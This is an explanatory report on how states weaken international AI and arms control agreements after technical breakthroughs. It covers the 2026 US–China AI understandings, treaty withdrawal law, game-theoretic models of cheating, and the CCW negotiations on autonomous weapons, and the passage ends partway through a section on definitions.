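# How international AI agreements are weakened after technical breakthroughs

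## The agreements that exist and the ways a treaty can be weakened

After a technical breakthrough, states that have accepted an international limit on a technology, or are still negotiating one, often press for its relaxation. A breakthrough here means a technical advance, real or claimed, that changes what the restricted technology can do, what it costs or how well others can monitor it. Relaxation means any change that lets a party do what the agreement previously forbade. States support these demands with technical claims that others dispute. Relaxation can be right, since some limits outlive their purpose and a treaty that cannot adapt may lose its members. Such disputes have a long history in arms control but a short one in artificial intelligence (AI), where most agreements are promises without legal force.

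A recent example dates from 19 November 2026, when US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The first wording would require a person behind a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might require one only for the order to open a campaign. Bessent did not define "major" or say what counts as involvement.

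The Chinese account is more general than the American one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff (2026) printed both accounts, and only the American one mentions military decisions.

The Shenzhen understanding is a political commitment, which is a promise between states, written or spoken, that has no legal force. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, but not every written agreement is a treaty. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration", and all three governments published versions of it (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). It commits them to a dialogue on nuclear risks but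 gives no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. Spoken statements can occasionally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the court found that France had meant to bind itself, but a minister's summary of a private conversation falls far short of such a commitment.

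An earlier promise between the same two countries is harder to weaken. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Lima statement is also a political commitment, with no inspectors and no penalty. But it concerns one decision, which very few people in either country can make, and a government that abandoned it would have to contradict its own published text. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more and would be much easier to relax, since an official would only have to describe it differently next time.

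### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China also have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, both announced around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed on the American term. Treaty negotiators deal with such differences by specifying which language versions are authoritative.

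Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, and these gaps matter more than the difference in name. There is still a need for the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got into the other's infrastructure. Such a channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not restrict anyone's development of AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the Washington summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

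A wider group of states has issued declarations on military AI, but the large powers have supported them inconsistently. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed the closing call to action. China declined to endorse the document from the 2024 Seoul summit. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. AI technology improved between the summits, but the US administration also changed, and the sequence alone cannot separate the effects of the two. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, without China or Russia. A Paris summit in February 2025 produced another declaration, on human control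 of AI-enabled weapons.

The UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2025. It passed by 167 votes to 5, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.

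That leaves one general AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not national defence. None of these agreements limits how capable AI systems may become, and one that would does not seem close. VOA reported that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

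### The life of a treaty

A treaty passes through a fixed order of steps, and states can weaken it at every one. The first is negotiation, when delegates settle the text. The usual way to weaken a treaty at this step is dilution, which means narrowing definitions, adding exemptions or turning duties into recommendations until the reluctant states can accept the result. The consensus rule gives those states great leverage, because a decision passes only if no party objects. The 128 parties to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) follow this rule. In their talks on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention), a few states have insisted that the text refer only to "lethal" ones.

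The next stage is signature, by which a state shows that it intends to join. Under the law of treaties, it must then not defeat the agreement's purpose while it decides whether to join. The simplest way to weaken a treaty at this stage is not to sign it. The United States, Russia and China, for example, never signed the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines.

A state ratifies a treaty when it formally consents to be bound by it, normally after its parliament approves. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must approve, so a minority can block a treaty the president has signed. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has still not entered into force. The Senate's objections were partly about verification, the means by which parties check that others comply. For a test ban, these include seismometers, which record the tremor of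 an explosion, and on-site inspectors. Verification comes up in nearly every dispute over relaxing a treaty, because a state that doubts it can detect cheating has a reason, or a pretext, to refuse limits on itself.

Parties to a treaty have to apply its existing wording to new technology, which gives a government the chance to reinterpret the treaty without amending it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, allowed the testing of space-based defences built on newer technology. Reinterpretation is attractive because one party can attempt it alone, without a vote or a notice period.

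A treaty can weaken even if its text and interpretation stay the same, because the technology changes. Numerical limits are the most vulnerable to this, and the most important one in AI proposals is the compute threshold. This is a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, above which a government or treaty would ban the training run or require monitoring. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of a word) of training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

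That is somewhat below the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute thresholds work because more training compute tends to produce more capable models. But this relationship is empirical, and it shifts with algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a developer can build under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 10²⁵. If the parties don't lower the limit in response, the treaty becomes weaker even though its text hasn't changed.

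Parties can also amend the text. Amendment is slow because it normally requires wide agreement, but it is the most transparent way to relax a treaty because everyone can see the new limit. In 1996 the members of the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe redrew its map so that Russia could keep more tanks and artillery near its northern and southern borders. A treaty can also contain a relaxation condition, which loosens the limits once the parties agree that some event has occurred. Several drafts for halting advanced AI include one, and the parties would then argue over who decides whether the condition has been met.

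A treaty may end when a party withdraws. Most arms control agreements contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out how, for what reasons and with how much notice a party may leave. The United States used the ABM Treaty's clause to leave in June 2002, after giving six months' notice. A credible threat to leave can also persuade the other parties to loosen the terms. Some treaties also have a sunset clause, which ends them on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. New START, which capped the deployed strategic nuclear arms of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Ozimek reports that US officials want China included in any replacement, but China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions.

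A political commitment has almost none of these steps. Delegates may negotiate its wording, but no parliament ratifies it and governments can drop it without notice. Each step that slows a treaty's adoption also slows a government that later wants to loosen it, and the existing promises on AI lack that protection.

### Evidence from arms control and its limits

No treaty caps AI capability, so no government has had such a cap to relax. The direct evidence consists of AI texts that states softened while drafting them or soon after adopting them. This evidence is recent and useful, but it cannot show how a binding limit holds up over twenty years of technical change, whereas arms control treaties can. Draft AI treaties are weaker evidence still, because readers can identify provisions that might fail but no state has tested them.

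The comparison with weapons rests on similar motives and legal procedures. A government faces a similar choice about whether to keep a promise when it expects an advantage from a new interceptor or a new AI model, and it has the same ways out under the law of treaties. The weapons and the models themselves are much less alike. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors could count them. A trained AI model is a set of files that anyone who holds them can copy, so deleting one copy does little to show that the model is gone.

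Chips are closer to missiles in this respect. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research that calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", which is a large part of the case for limits on training runs. But whoever holds the chips is not always the one using them. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. An inspector who counts the machines in a building would still have to find out who is running what on them. A limit on training also would not restrict a powerful model that already exists and has spread.

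Another difference is that governments owned the missiles they ordered from contractors during the Cold War, while private companies now design, train and sell the leading AI systems. A state that accepts a limit must therefore also impose it on its own industry, through domestic law that the industry can lobby against. The companies also hold the best evidence about what their systems can do, and they have a financial stake in what that evidence shows. In a milder version of this problem, private chemical plants accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that commercial ownership makes verification harder but not impossible.

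Finally, civil and military uses of AI overlap. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have mandates for non-military AI only. But the same underlying model can help an office write letters and an army sort intelligence, so a cap on its capability would restrict both. The ABM Treaty's limits on missile interceptors took no products away from civilians, whereas a cap on AI would deprive businesses, hospitals and laboratories of benefits every year it stayed in force, and they would lose more with each advance they had to forgo. An AI treaty would therefore probably face more pressure than the missile treaties did.

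## When a breakthrough makes leaving pay, and how the threat of exit is used

A government that wants to break a limit has to weigh the gain against what it would lose once the other side responded. Game theorists describe this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate. Here the players are two states whose treaty limits a technology. In each round, which might stand for a year, each state either respects the limit or breaks it.

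A state that cheats while the other complies gets a payoff of T. If both comply, each gets R, and if both break the limit, they enter an open race and each gets P. T is the highest of the three payoffs and P the lowest. A payoff one round away is worth only a fraction, d, of the same payoff today. This discount factor is low for a government that expects to lose power soon. Suppose that the first discovery of cheating starts a race that never ends.

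A state that always complies gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in total. Complying pays at least as well as cheating if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the bound is 2/4, or 0.5. Two states with a discount factor of 0.6 therefore comply, since restraint is worth 7.5 to each of them and cheating only 6.5. Now suppose a breakthrough raises T to 9, because a state that secretly built the new weapon would gain a much larger lead. The bound rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Cheating is now worth 10.5 to each state and restraint is still worth 7.5, so the treaty fails even though neither government has become more hostile or short-sighted.

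This result assumes that the breakthrough leaves P, the value of an open race, unchanged, but a technology that rewards cheating may also make racing more dangerous. If P falls from 1 to −1, the bound is 6/10 and the treaty just survives. People disagree about the value of P for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a race could end in human extinction whichever country led it, which would make P extremely low for both sides. A government that expects to win the race safely would put P much higher.

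The calculation also assumes that the other side discovers cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If both states are more patient, with d = 0.8, their treaty could survive a detection time of three rounds before the breakthrough, since 0.8³ is 0.51, but not four. Once T has risen to 9, it can survive only one, since the bound is 0.75 and 0.8² is 0.64. The parties therefore need faster verification after a breakthrough, which may also have made verification harder.

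The parties could instead loosen the treaty to let both of them build a limited amount of the new technology. Suppose R then falls to 2.5, because both now pay for the technology and live with its risks, and T falls to 4.5, because a cheater gains less over a rival that already has some of it. The bound is then 2/3.5, or about 0.57, so the two states with d = 0.6 comply again. Each gets 6.25 in total, which is less than the 7.5 of the old treaty but much more than the 2.5 of a permanent race. A cautious party may therefore accept the looser treaty even if it thinks the old limit was better.

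But relaxing the limits only works if it reduces the temptation to cheat enough. In this example, the treaty fails again if T is above 4.75. Looser limits can also increase the temptation, since a state with legal factories and trained crews can break the remaining limits faster than one starting from nothing.

### Claims that the other side cannot check

A state that leaves openly gives up the surprise that makes cheating worthwhile. In the example above, it would give up restraint worth 3 for a race worth 1. Leaving openly makes sense only for a state that expects to do well in the race. Suppose only one state has made the breakthrough, and a race is now worth 3.5 to it and still 1 to the other. The leader would then do better by leaving a treaty worth 3, however much it values future payoffs. But both states would prefer a revised treaty worth 4 to the leader and 2 to its rival over a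 race, and the leader can demand one by threatening to leave.

The rival may be unable to check whether the breakthrough is real. If it gives in, it gets 2 either way. If it refuses, it keeps its 3 when the claim is a bluff and falls to 1 when the claim is true. If q is the probability that the claim is true, refusing gives it an average of 3 − 2q, so it should give in only if q is above one half. The claim itself is poor evidence, because a state without a breakthrough has the same reason to make it. Always giving in would also encourage more claims.

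James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) described two obstacles to bargaining between states. The first is that states know their own strength better than others do and have reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later to demand more. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large and rapid shift in power can make a bargain fail even when neither side is hiding anything, because the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2011) applied similar reasoning to the spread of new military technologies. A rival may therefore reject a treaty concession that would satisfy the leading state today if the concession would also help the leader make a bigger demand in five years.

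The leading state could prove its claim by opening its laboratories, but it may then lose the advantage it is claiming. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is and how to attack it.

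Civilian uses of a technology add to the difficulty. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is deeply embedded. AI seems to have both problems. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft treaty.

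Even when a state can prove its claim, the proof may not calm its rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a race to adopt a dangerous military technology in which each state trades safety for speed and an accident would harm everyone. When the states learn how capable their rivals are, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they are nearly level. In the model, public information is generally safer than secrecy, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead brings a large chance of victory. Many people expect a race for advanced AI to be highly decisive, so more openness between the leading states would not necessarily make them safer.

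*Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models treaties already in force. The parties don't know at first whom an agreement will favour, and each leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that it is on the losing side. In the model, even agreements that benefit the parties overall eventually end this way. Slow rulings on disputes and ambiguous wording can therefore be useful under some conditions, because they delay the parties from learning who is losing. A breakthrough speeds this up, since it can show within weeks whom a limit hurts most.

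A treaty's history may offer some protection. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), argues that states comply only as long as others do and are often unsure whether others are complying, so a long record with few violations reassures them. A new AI treaty would have no such record, so its members would have more reason to believe the first rumour of cheating.

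### The law of leaving a treaty

International law separates leaving a treaty from breaking it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes exit as a public and lawful act, whereas a state that breaks a treaty usually hides the breach. A state that follows the exit procedure avoids the treaty's own penalties, and the remaining members get no right to retaliate by breaking their obligations. But the leaving state loses its seat at meetings and its influence over later rules. It also remains responsible for violations it committed before its departure took effect (Helfer, *Exiting Custom*).

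Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give reasons. Those in arms control treaties usually do, but they let the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons are sufficient. Article XV of the ABM Treaty allowed a party to withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and later treaties copied this wording. The other party receives a statement of those events but cannot appeal against it. A government that believes it or its rival has made a breakthrough can therefore use such a clause without proving anything.

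States without a usable withdrawal clause have to rely on the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, Article 56 presumes that a party may not leave on its own. Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so only by unanimous agreement, although a state especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. A technical breakthrough doesn't trigger Article 60 unless a party has also committed a material breach, so a state that wants to leave has a reason to accuse its rival of cheating.

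Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are strict, and a breakthrough may not meet them. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. Hungary argued in part that environmental knowledge had advanced, but the court did not consider such advances completely unforeseen.

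The same objection would apply more strongly to a treaty written because negotiators expected rapid technical progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But negotiators who had discussed that danger could hardly call it unforeseen later, so they would do better to write it into the withdrawal clause.

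Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of a sample of international agreements. Escape clauses, which release a party from some duties while it stays a member, appeared in 19 percent. Some agreements had both, and only about 6 percent had neither and no end date. Scholars disagree about how easy exit affects the original bargain. Helfer argues that it works like insurance and lets states accept stricter limits than they otherwise would. In the economic model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the possibility of exit makes it best to start with less cooperation. Both can be true, since a determined government can leave a treaty even if it has no exit clause.

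States use withdrawal clauses more often than lawyers used to assume, though still rarely. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5 percent) had lost at least one member through withdrawal. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, and the share was 14 percent for those concluded between 1945 and 1949. In some cases, a government was dropping an obsolete agreement or replacing it with a newer version. The records seldom include a motive, so we can't tell from these counts how often new technology was the cause. Helfer also left out two-party treaties such as the ABM Treaty, which end when one side leaves.

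The counts also leave out threats that succeeded. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed to accident victims. It cancelled the notice the next year, shortly before the withdrawal was due to take effect, after the airlines had agreed to pay much more. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and suspended the decision one day before it would have become final. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for freezing its nuclear programme. When that deal collapsed, North Korea declared in January 2003 that it needed only one more day to complete its exit. Many states still don't accept that it left lawfully.

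Both episodes took place during a notice period, which gives the other parties time to bargain or prepare. A long notice period makes exit less attractive, because the leaving state remains bound by the treaty's limits while its rivals prepare. Finke proposes four months for an AI treaty. He puts this at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so most of them require longer notice. Notice periods in arms control treaties vary widely.

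| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None | Japan, notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2019 |
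| Anti-personnel mine convention (1997) | Six months, longer in wartime | Full explanation | Five states, 2025–26 |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Extraordinary events | None, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

A notice period protects the other parties less when the advantage comes from knowledge. A shipyard needs years to build a battleship, but a laboratory that has already found a better training method can use it the day after the treaty ends.

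### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides destroyed the last of their declared missiles. From then on, each side relied on its own satellites and intelligence services. In July 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the permitted range. Russian officials replied that they did not know which missile the Americans meant. In late 2017 the United States identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it broke the treaty.

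The dispute was about how far the missile could fly. The treaty let a party test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range. Coats said Russia had completed the programme by 2015. The US government shared its evidence with its NATO allies, who accepted the conclusion, but it did not publish the flight data, which would have revealed how it tracks Russian tests.

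At an exhibition in January 2019, Russia's defence ministry showed foreign officers a launcher and the canister that holds the missile, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away. The display could not have confirmed that figure anyway, because the range depends on the fuel and engine inside the missile, which a visitor cannot judge from a canister.

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty. It said that the launchers at a US missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that some American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the target rockets in US missile defence tests were themselves banned missiles. The United States rejected all three charges and said that the Romanian site lacked the equipment and software to fire Tomahawks.

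President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and said it would build the missiles the treaty banned unless Russia and China both agreed to stop. In December his administration gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Neither country offered what Washington wanted, and on 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice under the treaty's "supreme interests" clause. It also suspended its obligations immediately because of Russia's material breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this, and the United States can use it as customary law although it never ratified the convention. Russia suspended the treaty too, and it ended on 2 August 2019.

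The case fits the repeated game fairly well. Detection was slow without inspections, so cheating offered several years of advantage before any punishment. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The delay of nearly five years between the public accusation and the exit supports this argument, although the United States did eventually act.

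Russia's missile only partly explains the American decision. China was outside the treaty, and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would have violated it. China's build-up would have made restraint less valuable to the United States even if Russia had complied. Ground-launched cruise missiles were already a mature technology, and the balance had shifted without any dramatic invention because more countries could build accurate ones in large numbers.

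Later events partly supported each side's accusations. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land launcher of the same family as those in Romania, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The test showed that such a launcher could do what Russia had said, but not that the launchers in Romania had the necessary equipment. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August. A Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the missile's range was far above 480 kilometres by 2025. However, Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the missile may have changed since 2019.

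After the American exit, Russia had promised not to deploy missiles of this class unless the United States did so first. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry said Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing US launchers in the Philippines and planned US deployments in Germany. Russia then stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus. The threat to leave had won no concessions, and both sides now had weapons that the treaty had banned.

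### The landmine treaty

Five European states left the anti-personnel mine convention between December 2025 and February 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left first, on 27 December, and Finland and Poland followed. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. They said the military threat had grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and that their armies needed every means of defending the border. Russia, which is not a member, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The five governments based their case on a war that anyone could see, not on a new type of mine, so nobody had to verify a technical claim.

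In the repeated game, this is a fall in R. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T stays at 5 and P at 1, the bound rises to 0.75, the same value as when the breakthrough raised T to 9. The rest of the model fits less well. Finland never practiced restraint in exchange for Norway's or Austria's, and no remaining member was going to retaliate by laying mines against Finland. The main harm to Finland from leaving was to its reputation, and the other four states shared that harm.

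The five also did not use the threat of exit to bargain for softer terms. The convention allows no reservations, so a state that wanted mines only for its own border could not lawfully use them there and remain a member. It could have proposed an amendment, but two thirds of the members would have had to agree, and most face no comparable threat. A treaty's strict rules may therefore survive intact while the members that feel most exposed leave.

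Ukraine had even less room to leave, because a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends stays in the convention until the fighting ends. This rule is meant to stop states from leaving just when they most want to use mines. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention, and several members objected that the text contains no such option. Ukraine was still legally bound by the convention but no longer accepted its limits.

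## Weakening the text during negotiation

Weakening a treaty during negotiation is easier than leaving it later, because a government doesn't have to withdraw to escape a limit that was left out of the final text. It is also harder for outsiders to follow, because delegates settle much of the wording in closed rooms. The CCW talks on autonomous weapon systems give a rare view of the process, since several drafts and many of the speeches from 2026 are public.

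In 2016, the CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds. Article 36, a British campaign group, predicted in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that states would weaken the text during the coming session and probably fail to reach consensus on it.

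### From the December text to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, defined lethal autonomous weapons systems as those that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. It prohibited their use where nobody could anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as required by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, such as limits on the duration and area of an operation. Another paragraph barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that they could not use lawfully.

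UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the chair's draft report to 7 July 2026 and a revised draft to 3 September. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the July draft paragraph by paragraph. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Delegates were still working in the early hours of the 5th, but the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version had lost. The chair summarised the final report for the CCW's parties a week later.

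| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention | A definition the ICRC called workable | "Is capable of" doing so, with a new sentence on targets that personnel chose themselves |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four specific measures | "Control and human judgment", in the chair's and Türkiye's descriptions |
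| Making or stockpiling unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Still included | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required | Absent |

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling on 3 September. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked making existing duties look optional (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). He preferred to leave the matter to a future negotiation. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the draft. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against any "further deletion or dilution".

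More deletions followed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises the Washington Post's reconstruction of that day, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left at the organisers' request. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Neither government answered the Post's questions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, where Austria's delegate gave a similar account. Without naming anyone, he said a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some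 of them fundamental.

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The texts partly support this charge. The December version contained none of the four technical properties in the table's last row. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported complaints in January that they were missing, although states had agreed on such language before. The properties returned in the July draft and disappeared again in September. The December version also did not explicitly require a human to review each target picked by AI. It called more vaguely for a human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular" those concerning the effects of the weapon's targeting functions.

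Other losses are clear whichever draft is the starting point. The December text applied its rules to "the design, development, and use" of the weapons, called for "due regard for ethical considerations", and required compliance with international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch found that the final version drops the references to design, development and ethics, and refers only to international humanitarian law (IHL). The chair's summary used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", but neither wording covers policing. The ICRC had warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to police forces, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

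The December text included a safeguard under which states were to restrict these weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The July draft had already dropped it, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

Some changes made the text stronger or at least tidier. In the December text, states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. By the last day the paragraph on reviews apparently used "must", since Türkiye listed it among the wording whose meaning it wanted to limit. The deleted paragraph on manufacture had also let states keep unlawful systems for training and for developing countermeasures, and Acheson reported that one observer wanted the whole paragraph removed for that reason. The September report is clearly weaker than the July draft. It is also weaker than the December text on scope, ethics and manufacture,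 but not on every point.

### Narrower definitions and weaker words

A narrower definition exempts some weapons from a treaty without changing its rules. Much of the argument in Geneva was therefore about two words, one of which was "lethal". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep it in the name of the weapons. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others wanted to drop it, because international humanitarian law does not classify weapons by whether they kill and because an autonomous weapon can also wound people or destroy property. The chair kept the word but added a sentence saying that non-lethal use does not exclude a system from the definition.

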